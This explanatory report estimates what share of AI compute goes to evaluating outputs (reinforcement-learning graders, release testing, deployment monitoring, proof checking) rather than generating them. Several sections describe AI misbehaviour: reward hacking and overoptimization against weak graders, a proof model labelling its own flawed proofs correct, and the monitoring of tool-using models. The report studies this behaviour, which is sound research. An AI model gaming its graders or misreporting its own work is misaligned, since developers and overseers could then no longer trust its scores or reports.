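# How much compute should go to evaluating AI outputs rather than generating them

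## What counts as evaluation compute and how its share is calculated

Compute is the computing work done by the specialised chips that run AI models. A developer can use it to generate outputs, such as answers, computer code or mathematical proofs. It can also use compute to evaluate them, which includes grading answers, verifying proofs, testing a model before release and monitoring what the model does once people use it. More checking means less output from the same hardware, but with too little checking a developer may reward wrong answers in training, or overlook misuse and misbehaviour later. Every developer therefore has to decide how to divide its compute between the two.

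Published figures for evaluation compute range from about 1% to 20% and more. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe filters against misuse of Anthropic's Claude models that add about 1% to the compute of the conversations they screen. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute for monitoring models inside the company at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. These figures are compatible because they measure different jobs. Anthropic's filters screen for a few kinds of dangerous request, using only a very small classifier for most conversations, while OpenAI's monitors review the actions and reasoning of models that use tools. Both percentages are relative to the activity being checked, which may be a small part of what the company runs.

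### Tokens, training and inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which it uses in a long calculation to predict the next token. Training means adjusting the parameters, and inference means running the trained model to produce output.

Models first learn by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and whatever scores it is called a grader. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning as a loop of generation, assessment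 and training.

### Where developers evaluate outputs

Evaluation happens in five places, one of which is the assessment stage of reinforcement learning. The grader there may be a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on code, a reward model that turns an output into a numerical score, or a general language model with instructions to judge. Programs usually need the least compute. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) counted the arithmetic operations in a system that combines language models with code execution, and found that those outside the models were negligible compared with those inside them. A reward model normally makes a single pass over the finished answer, which takes considerably less compute than generating it, according to Besta and colleagues.

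Systems also evaluate when they choose among several answers to one question. Majority voting, one of the common techniques that *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) examines, keeps the most frequent answer. Counting votes takes almost no compute, so nearly all the compute goes to generating the extra answers. When a verifier scores each answer, some of the compute goes to evaluation instead.

Finished work may need checking before anyone relies on it. A proof checker checks a proof step by step, and a test suite or a second model checks a program.

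Before releasing a model, developers give it sets of tasks to find out what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously. They use its answers only as evidence, so the compute for generating them is best counted as evaluation compute, along with the compute for grading them. This leaves no separate generation compute to compare with, so it makes sense to compare the total with the compute used to train the model.

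Finally, evaluation uses compute while the model is in use, when a system monitors its conversations or actions for signs of trouble. Developers often build this monitoring as a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute is run on everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more.

### Overhead and share

Let G be the compute that goes into generating some outputs and E the compute that goes into evaluating them. The overhead is e = E/G. The share is s = E/(G + E), the evaluation part of the combined bill. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by G gives

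s = e/(1 + e).

By OpenAI's figure, monitors use 20 chip-hours for every 100 chip-hours of inference they monitor. Monitoring therefore accounts for 20 of every 120 chip-hours, so a 20% overhead is a 16.7% share. Overhead (e) can also be calculated from share (s) as e = s/(1 − s), so a developer that set aside 20% of a combined budget for evaluation would have an overhead of 25%. The two measures are almost equal at 1%, but when evaluation uses as much compute as generation, the overhead is 100% and the share is 50%.

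The
 share depends more on how much of the compute is monitored than on this conversion. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 chip-hours, half of them for inference, and monitors a quarter of that inference at a 20% overhead. Monitoring then covers 125 chip-hours and adds 25, which brings the laboratory's total to 1,025. The same monitoring could be reported as 20% of the compute it covers or 2.4% of the laboratory's total.

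### What a grader costs beside a generator

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters count. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the rule in this form and notes that it omits the multiplications a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. These grow with the length of the text, so the rule works best on short texts.

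Suppose the generator has N active parameters, reads r tokens of question and writes w tokens of answer. The grader has M active parameters, reads R tokens and writes W. The generator needs about 2N(r + w) operations and the grader about 2M(R + W). The overhead is the ratio of the two:

e = (M/N) × (R + W)/(r + w).

Often the grader reads the same text that the generator read and wrote, then outputs only a score. The second fraction is then close to one, so the overhead is about the ratio of the grader's size to the generator's. That is about 5% for a grader one-twentieth the generator's size and about 100% for one of equal size.

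That last figure is usually too high as a measure of chip time, because reading a token takes less chip time than writing one. The text a model reads already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in one parallel pass and use each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. When the model writes, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the full calculation once per token. It spends much of that time fetching parameters, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this leaves its arithmetic units idle.

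Operators recover much of the waste by batching, which means writing the next token for many requests at once so that they share each fetch of the parameters. In the simplest case, which Erdil (2025) models in *Inference economics of language models*, chip time per token is the larger of the arithmetic time and the parameter-fetching time divided by the number of requests in the batch. With a large enough batch, arithmetic becomes the limit, and writing a token would take no more chip time than reading one. Real systems do not reach that point, partly because each request has its own stored record of the text so far, which has to be fetched separately. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) estimates that fetching this record took 73% of writing time for one open model and 86% for another, on texts of up to 244,000 tokens.

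Writing a token takes longer than reading one, but the gap narrows when a chip handles many requests at once. In *SARATHI* (2023), writing took 200 times as long as reading with a single request and 16.7 times as long with a batch of eighteen. On newer chips with heavy batching, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reached 26,200 tokens read and 10,100 written per chip per second with models from the company DeepSeek, a ratio of 2.6. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 and 13,386, a ratio of just under 2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a ratio of 5. Prices include the seller's margin, so the measured speeds are a better guide to cost.

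To put this into the formula, let c be the chip time for reading a token divided by the chip time for writing one. If both models run equally efficiently, the overhead in chip time is

e = (M/N) × (cR + W)/(cr + w).

Suppose c is 0.4, close to the vLLM result. A generator with 100 billion active parameters reads a 1,000-token question and writes a 4,000-token answer. If one unit is the compute the generator uses to write one token, it uses 0.4 × 1,000 + 4,000 = 4,400 units. A grader with 5 billion parameters reads all 5,000 tokens and writes a score. It uses 0.05 × 0.4 × 5,000 = 100 units, an overhead of 2.3%.

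If the grader is as large as the generator and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, it uses 0.4 × 5,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 units, so evaluation uses more compute than generation did. The table adds two intermediate cases.

| Grader | Overhead in operations | Overhead in chip time | Share in chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, score only | 5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 100 billion parameters, verdict only | 100% | 45% | 31% |
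| 100 billion parameters, 3,000 tokens of reasoning | 160% | 114% | 53% |
| Small grader on every answer, reasoning grader on 5% of them | 13% | 8.0% | 7.4% |

The overhead for the same answers can therefore be 2% or 114%, depending on the grader and how it grades them. The higher overhead can be worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak model monitors a stronger one better when it has more compute to reason with. The last row shows the usual compromise, which lets a developer use a compute-intensive grader and still report an overhead below 10%.

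The mix of reading and writing in the original work also matters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites usage data in which requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, averaged about 5,400 tokens read and 600 written in late 2025. The generator mostly reads in these requests, so it benefits almost as much as the grader from the lower chip time needed per token read. A grader of equal size that gives only a verdict would use 87% as much chip time as the generator, compared with 45% in the table.

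Repeated reading can further increase evaluation compute. Without caching, a monitor that looks at an agent's record after every action would read the early part of that record dozens of times. Caching avoids most of this by keeping the results of earlier reading and processing only what is new. Anthropic normally charges 10% of the standard input price for tokens that a model has already read, and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1. A cache works only for the model that made it, so a separate monitor still has to read everything once at full price.

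### Doubtful cases

Safety research is the largest item that people confuse with evaluation compute. Some of it involves judging outputs, but much of it involves training experimental models or studying how models work internally. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) and security as separate safeguards, and its 20% figure covers only monitoring. A laboratory may therefore use more or less compute for safety than for evaluation.

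Training a grader counts as evaluation compute, but it happens only once, and overhead figures normally leave it out. By Besta and colleagues' formulas, training takes six operations per parameter per token, about three times as many as a forward pass over the same text. Training the 5-billion-parameter grader from the example on a billion tokens would take as much arithmetic as grading 600,000 answers. This hardly matters if the grader grades millions of answers a day, but it could be most of the evaluation compute if a developer replaces the grader after a short experiment.

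Some forms of reinforcement learning run two models besides the reward model in the assessment stage. A critic predicts how well an unfinished attempt will score, which makes the training updates less noisy, and a reference model measures how far the model being trained has drifted from its starting point. Neither evaluates whether an output is good, so neither belongs in evaluation compute, but a developer that reported its whole assessment stage would include both. If all four models are the same size, the formulas of Besta and colleagues imply arithmetic equal to about ten passes per rollout, with one for generation, three for assessment and six for training. Evaluation's share is then 10% if only the reward model counts, and 30% if the whole assessment stage does.

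A probe is a tiny classifier that takes the generator's internal activity as its input. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe needs so few because the generator has already processed the text. Counting only the probe's extra operations as evaluation compute is fair, since the generator would have run anyway, but a developer without access to a model's internal activity cannot run the same check on it with so little compute.

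The hardest case to classify is a model that checks itself while it answers. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work", and such a model may spend many of its tokens on rereading, testing and correcting. This work is evaluation, but it is accounted for as generation because the checking tokens are in the same output stream as the rest of the answer and Anthropic bills them at the same $40 per million.

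## Grading answers during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning the grader scores every rollout, so even a small amount of compute per rollout adds up over the tens or hundreds of thousands in a run. The compute per rollout depends mainly on the kind of grader. It was small when reward models graded the answers, and it fell almost to zero when developers switched to simple programs for maths and code. It has risen again as developers train models on tasks that such programs can't grade.

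### InstructGPT's reward model

InstructGPT was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how 40 contractors ranked answers in sets of four to nine. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion. OpenAI kept the reward model small to save compute and because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

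The reward model read the same prompt and answer that the main model had read and written, so its overhead in arithmetic was close to the ratio of the two sizes, 6/175 or 3.4%. Generation is only part of the work of training, though. Each rollout also needed a pass through a reference copy of the main model, an update to the main model (worth about three passes), and a second 6-billion-parameter model that predicted scores and needed updates of its own. Per token, in billions of parameters, that comes to

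175 (generation) + 175 (reference) + 525 (update) + 6 (reward model) + 24 (score predictor) = 905,

and the reward model's share is 0.7%.

The paper doesn't report compute for grading separately, but it gives totals for each training stage in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Pre-training GPT-3 to predict text took 3,640. Fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on human-written examples took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of pre-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a much lower outside estimate, about 0.2%, but OpenAI was in a better position to know. If grading was 0.7% of the 60, it took 0.4 petaflop/s-days, about 0.01% of pre-training compute.

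Training the reward model probably took even less. The training set had 33,000 prompts, and if each had nine answers of 1,000 tokens, training would have taken about 0.12 petaflop/s-days. The contractors' time probably cost much more than the chips.

### Rules instead of reward models

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason, it used two rules instead of a reward model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. An accuracy rule checks the answer. For a maths problem, the answer has to appear in a set format so that a program can compare it with the known solution. A format rule checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required tags. The reward is the sum of the two scores, weighted equally.

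DeepSeek's first reason was reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores well without doing the task well. Its researchers had observed that neural reward models are prone to this in large-scale reinforcement learning. They added that retraining the reward models takes substantial compute and complicates the training pipeline.

Grading answers with rules takes very little compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a pair of models trained to reason in Cantonese, reports that grading in the first stage of reinforcement learning took 0.003 hours (11 seconds) over 150 steps, compared with about an hour for generation.

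Rule-based grading only works where a program can identify a good answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek brought back model-based rewards in a later stage of R1's training to cover helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek also used a model to grade DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs.

### Language models that grade against rubrics

For medical advice, legal analysis and other open-ended work, developers now often write a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, for each task. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −4, the last for a fault such as an unsafe dose. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and commits the fault gets a reward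 of (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

Grading against a list of criteria takes far more compute than matching an answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small open Qwen3 models with a dozen graders. Their medical tasks had about 12 criteria each. The graders judged up to three criteria per call, so they read each conversation and answer about four times, or roughly 5,400 tokens in all.

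One of the best graders, Google's Gemma 4 26B, took 0.51 seconds to grade each answer on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. At that rate, grading the 96,000 answers from a 100-step run takes about 14 chip-hours. The rest of the run took about 24 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, so grading accounts for 37% of the total. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the run took 12 chip-hours. Grading would account for 54% of that model's total if its answers took equally long to grade.

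Grading's share of the dollar cost depends even more on the choice of grader. Grading with Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 answers, or $43 for the run. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers used to judge the finished models, cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers when it graded one criterion at a time, so using it for a run would have cost about $12,800. Assuming $3 per chip-hour, the rest of the run would cost $72, and grading would account for 37% of the total with Gemma and 99% with Opus. Opus processed 3.9 times as many tokens, but most of the difference comes from its higher price per token.

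An earlier rubric-based run supports the same conclusion. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a training step took 115 seconds: 40 for generation, 60 for grading and 15 for the update. A lighter grader cut grading time to 18 seconds, and the trained model's score on a medical benchmark fell only slightly.

Learned graders can also take a large share of compute in maths. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) counted the arithmetic in training a 3-billion-parameter model under two kinds of reward. With rule-based rewards, grading was negligible, and updates took 72% of the compute in the best runs. The other rewards came from a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its result. This grader had 7 billion parameters, so by their formula it used seven units of compute for every three used in generation. Updates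 fell to 44% of the total, which leaves 17% for generation and 39% for grading.

### How long each stage takes

Engineers who build training systems measure each stage to find what slows a run down. The most useful comparison is in *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers three tasks run with the same model on the same hardware, 32 Nvidia H800 chips. *Dockerless* (2026) covers coding agents, which work on a program over many turns. *History Rhymes* (2025) measures generation separately but combines grading and updates. The table shows these beside the rubric and reward-model runs.

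| Run | Hardware | Share of | Generation | Grading | Updates | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*: 8B model, program as grader | about 4 GPUs | time | 37% | 0.1% | 22% | — |
| Gao, Zhao and colleagues: 14B model, maths, program as grader | 32 H800s | time | 72% | 5% | 23% | none |
| The same model, code, tests as grader | 32 H800s | time | 66% | 13% | 21% | counted as grading |
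| The same model, open-ended tasks, 7B judge | 32 H800s | time | 71% | 7% | 22% | none |
| *Dockerless*: 9B coding agent, tests or a model as grader | — | time, without updates | 93–98% | 2–7% | — | counted as grading where tests are the grader |
| *History Rhymes*: maths, answers up to 16,000 tokens | — | time | 91% | 9% with updates | see left | none |
| The same source, code | — | time | 84% | 16% with updates | see left | — |
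| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*: rubric grader | — | time | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| The same run, lighter grader | — | time | 55% | 25% | 21% | none |
| Plesner and colleagues: 8B model, medical rubrics, 26B grader | H100s | chip-hours | 63% with updates | 37% | see left | none |
| Wilhelm and Kao: 3B model, maths, 7B process reward model | — | operations | 17% | 39% | 44% | none |

Generation takes most of the time in most of these runs, mainly because a model takes longer to write a token than to read one. Generation's share rises as answers get longer. *History Rhymes* reports that it takes more than 95% of the time when answers can run to 32,000 tokens or more. Other measurements range from about 70%, in *SortedRL* (2026), to over 90%, in the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

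Some of that generation time is spent idle. In the *RollPacker* tests, the longest answers were 25 to 32 times as long as typical ones, and chips that finished early had to wait for the last answer in the batch. When the researchers rearranged the work to reduce the waiting, training on code ran 1.48 times as fast. If grading took as long as before, its share would have risen from 13% to about 19%. The grading figures may also include time spent running the reference model, which could explain why grading's share is 5% for maths, where a program checks the answers.

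Time per step can also hide grading altogether. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, grading finished answers while the model generates others would shorten the step from 115 seconds to 75, although the grader would still do 60 seconds of work. A developer that reserves a quarter of its chips for a judge uses a quarter of its chip-hours on grading, even if the judge is busy only 7% of the time. Chip-hours are therefore the better measure, but few papers report them by stage.

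None of the leading American laboratories appears to have published a breakdown like this for a current model. OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT are from 2022 and cover whole training runs. Most of the exact percentages come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) profiles CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, on 256 H100s. Generation took the most time, followed by updates and then grading.

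For frontier models, grading could take well under 1% of the training compute if programs mark nearly all the rollouts, or half if large models reason about each answer before scoring it. It is hard to narrow that range without knowing how large the grading models are and, most importantly, how many rollouts go to each kind of grader.

### What a weak grader costs

A grader that uses little compute may waste more than it saves if the model learns to exploit its errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in this kind of training, says that "a reward that can be satisfied the wrong way eventually will be". A human marker who overrates long essays does limited damage, but reinforcement learning repeatedly makes whatever scored well more likely, so a small bias in the grader can come to dominate the model's behaviour.

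InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a contractor would prefer 72% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another. This left many errors that the model being trained could exploit, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as that model moved away from its starting point.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from overoptimization develops. Having people judge every stage of training would have been too slow, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate it, used these as graders during training, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the grader used in training kept rising.

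Their formula for this curve, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it, is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in true reward. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It then shrinks, reaching zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

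A larger reward model mainly lowered β in these experiments, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. If α/β is 3 and a larger reward model reduces β by a quarter, the ratio becomes 4 and the best achievable gain roughly doubles. A developer with the smaller reward model could not catch up by training longer, since that would only take it further past its own peak. More training data for the reward model also changed the constants, but less regularly, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no explicit law for it.

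Failures were less predictable in the rubric experiments of 2026. On the harder medical tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 before training and 0.34 after training with either of two Gemma graders. It reached 0.21 when the grader was LFM2 24B, which agreed with the reference graders on only about half of the criteria. With the same grader, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one token.

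However, a grader's accuracy did not always predict how well the trained model scored. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference graders on 77% of the criteria, nearly as many as the smaller Gemma, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its grades ended at 0.08, half its starting score. The researchers could not explain this result.

They also found that Gemma 4 26B captured 95% of the improvement available from the best grader in each comparison, at about 1% of the price of the reference graders. This is good evidence that a cheap grader can be enough, but it does not show that a better one would add nothing, because no run used a reference grader for training and the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results. In the legal and financial runs, the answers also grew until many hit the 5,000-token limit, regardless of the grader. Some of that growth may have been reward hacking, which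 the researchers did not test for.

### More rollouts or a better grader

With a fixed compute budget, a developer that spends more on a better grader can generate fewer rollouts. How worthwhile that trade is depends on the kind of errors the weaker grader makes. Random errors are the easiest to analyse.

If a grader rejects a correct answer with probability p and accepts a wrong one with probability x, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − p and a wrong one earns x. The model learns from the difference between these rewards, which shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − x. More rollouts can make up for this, since random errors average out. If the model gets about half its answers right and errors are equally common in both directions, the number of rollouts must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − p − x)². With 30% errors each way, that is 1/0.4², or 6.3 times as many.

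Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested the trade-off on grade-school maths problems. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, grading answers with a program that checked them against the correct ones, then flipping some of its verdicts at random. The rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones each ranged from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points, and the model made 8, 16 or 32 attempts at each question. The team did one training run for each of the 108 combinations at each model size. The final tests used the program without the added errors.

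For the larger model, the equation they fitted to the final accuracy y was

y = −0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.565x + 0.577p + 0.0344 log₂ r + 0.508,

where r is the number of rollouts per question. Each doubling of the rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points, or 6.2 in the corresponding equation for the smaller model. Dividing the accuracy lost to errors by these amounts gives the number of doublings that would make up for it. The table compares the result with the simple rule.

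| Errors in each direction | Extra rollouts by the simple rule | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | none needed |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 2.2 times | none needed |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 6.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 28 times | 36 times |

The smaller model follows the rule surprisingly closely. The larger one tolerates moderate errors much better, and its equation predicts that 20% errors in each direction would raise accuracy by 7 points. This predicted gain is probably an artefact of fitting a simple curve to single runs. The figures for 40% are rough extrapolations, because they lie far outside the range of rollouts the researchers used.

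The paper concludes that verifier quality and compute are not interchangeable, but its main experiment varied the number of rollouts only fourfold. In an appendix that covers a sixteenfold range, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 30% errors and 64 rollouts per question than with no errors and 4 rollouts. The extra compute made up for the errors, but it took up to 16 times as much generation.

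Its other main claim is that rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones. The fitted equations give this little support. If the grader makes only one of these errors, at a 50% rate, the larger model's accuracy differs by at most about two points depending on which error it is. The smaller model shows the opposite of the claim, losing 14 points when the grader accepts wrong answers and 10 when it rejects correct ones. A developer should probably not design its grader around this claim until someone repeats the runs.

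The table also gives a rough limit on what a better grader is worth. If a 20% error rate means 2.2 times as many rollouts, removing the errors is worth up to 1.2 times the compute of generating a rollout and learning from it. Every grader in the stage-by-stage table uses less than that. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, removing the same errors would be worth nothing. An earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite is closer to the result for that model: random errors of up to 20% in the grading of code lowered performance by only about one point. The case for spending compute to remove random errors is therefore strong at a 40% error rate but doubtful at 20%.

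Each extra rollout also helps less as the number of rollouts grows. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per question rises with the compute budget and then levels off, and that it levels off earlier when the problems are hard or few. They counted only the compute for generating answers, so their results cannot show when a better grader becomes a better use of compute than more rollouts.

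Systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out over more rollouts. If a grader overrates long answers, more rollouts only give the model more chances to learn to write them. A better grader is most likely to be worth its compute when errors are of this kind. *Dockerless* directly compares three graders used to train the same coding agent. The first ran the project's tests. The second was an existing model that scored the finished code without examining the rest of the project. The third, also called Dockerless, was a model that explored the project before giving a score.

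| Grader in training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Existing scoring model | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The three benchmarks measure how many real software problems the agent solves. Training with the existing scoring model brought no improvement on any of them, so the compute used for those rollouts had no measurable benefit. Training with Dockerless brought small gains, 1.4 points on the first benchmark and 2.3 on the second. Dockerless is a slow grader, taking about 180 seconds per rollout, but the rollout itself took 2,308 seconds, so removing the grader would have freed enough time for at most 8% more rollouts.

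## Checking mathematical proofs and computer code

A small evaluation budget is enough only if checking work is much easier than producing it. For some problems, it clearly is. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only one multiplication to confirm it. It is less clear that proofs and programs are much easier to check than to write, because a checker can reject one after finding a single error but must rule out every error to accept it. The compute needed to do that depends largely on how much of the reasoning the writer has spelled out in a form that software can check.

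### Proofs in ordinary language

Comparing a final answer with the known solution doesn't work for proofs, because many problems have no numerical answer and a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a language model to judge proofs. This verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a set of sample proofs, and the verifier's reward in training was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians'.

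Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned full marks even if it had invented the flaw. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also used in the reward, some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

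When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, DeepSeek's proof-writing model tended to label the proof correct even where the verifier easily found faults. DeepSeek then trained the model to assess its own proofs honestly. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%, so each rollout needs at least two judgements.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek automated the labelling of these examples:

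1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

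One label therefore takes between n and n(1 + m) model calls. With plausible values of n = 16 analyses and m = 8 checks of each, labelling one proof takes up to 144 calls. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

DeepSeek used even more checking when it ran the finished model on the hardest problems. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every later round, the model took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, each based on one of that proof's analyses, for a total of 512 new proofs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also got 64 analyses, as the stopping rule suggests, a search that ran all 16 rounds produced 8,256 proofs and 528,384 analyses per problem.

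The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the split depends on how much compute an analysis takes relative to a proof. If that ratio is f, evaluation's share of the compute is 64f/(1 + 64f). Shao and colleagues don't report f, but the share is high for any likely value of f.

| Compute for one analysis, relative to one proof | Overhead | Evaluation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6,400% | 98% |
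| One quarter | 1,600% | 94% |
| One tenth | 640% | 86% |
| One sixty-fourth | 100% | 50% |

The last row is probably unachievable. The model could use up to 128,000 tokens on an attempt, and a sixty-fourth of that leaves 2,000 tokens for both reading the proof and reasoning about it. Checking a proof once may well be easier than writing it, but checking it thoroughly enough to trust took most of the compute.

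Repetition helps because a single analysis can miss a fault. If each analysis has a 5% chance of catching it, and the chances are independent, all 64 miss it with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%. False alarms add up in the same way. A verifier that wrongly faults a correct proof 1% of the time would pass it on all 64 checks only 53% of the time, so the effort to stop the verifier reporting nonexistent faults was worthwhile. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because the same model does all 64 analyses, and a fault it can't detect will survive every one.

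The method worked well on competition problems. Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had all passed their 64 checks.

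### Proofs written in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Compiling a Lean file expands it into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Several people have published how long their checks took. Sutherland ran two independent checkers, nanoda and con-leche, on the original (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,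 2026). Rubinstein ran six kernels on the short version (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The compile times come from a report by Jay for the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, 2026).

| Version | Check | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million lines | con-leche, on the compiled proof | 3 min 15 s | 64 threads |
| 17 million lines | nanoda, on the compiled proof | 27 min 42 s | 80 threads |
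| 17 million lines | full compile | 21 hours | a large Amazon cloud machine |
| 76,000 lines | full compile, with Mathlib already compiled | 1–2 hours | 12 cores, 24 GB of memory |
| 76,000 lines | comparison of statements and six kernels | 5 hours | a university cluster |

A thread is one stream of work on a processor, and a core usually runs two. The nanoda check took 37 thread-hours, about ten times the 3.5 that the con-leche check took for the same proof. At 5 cents per thread-hour, a typical cloud price, they would cost about $1.85 and $0.17. Compiling accounts for most of the cost. If the Amazon machine had 96 cores, its 21 hours would come to about 2,000 core-hours, or $200. The short version takes 12 to 24 core-hours, or roughly $2.

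Writing the proof took much more compute, although Anthropic has not said how much. A rough minimum is the price of writing out the final text once. At 15 tokens per line, 17 million lines are about 255 million tokens, which would cost about $10,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. One full compile and one independent check would then add about 2%. The true overhead of these final checks is probably lower, since the estimate leaves out Claude's reasoning and failed attempts. It also leaves out the compute that Lean used to check drafts, which could be substantial.

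In practice, people repeat the final check. Dozens of people compiled the original within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Fifty compiles at $200 each would cost $10,000, as much as that minimum estimate for writing the proof.

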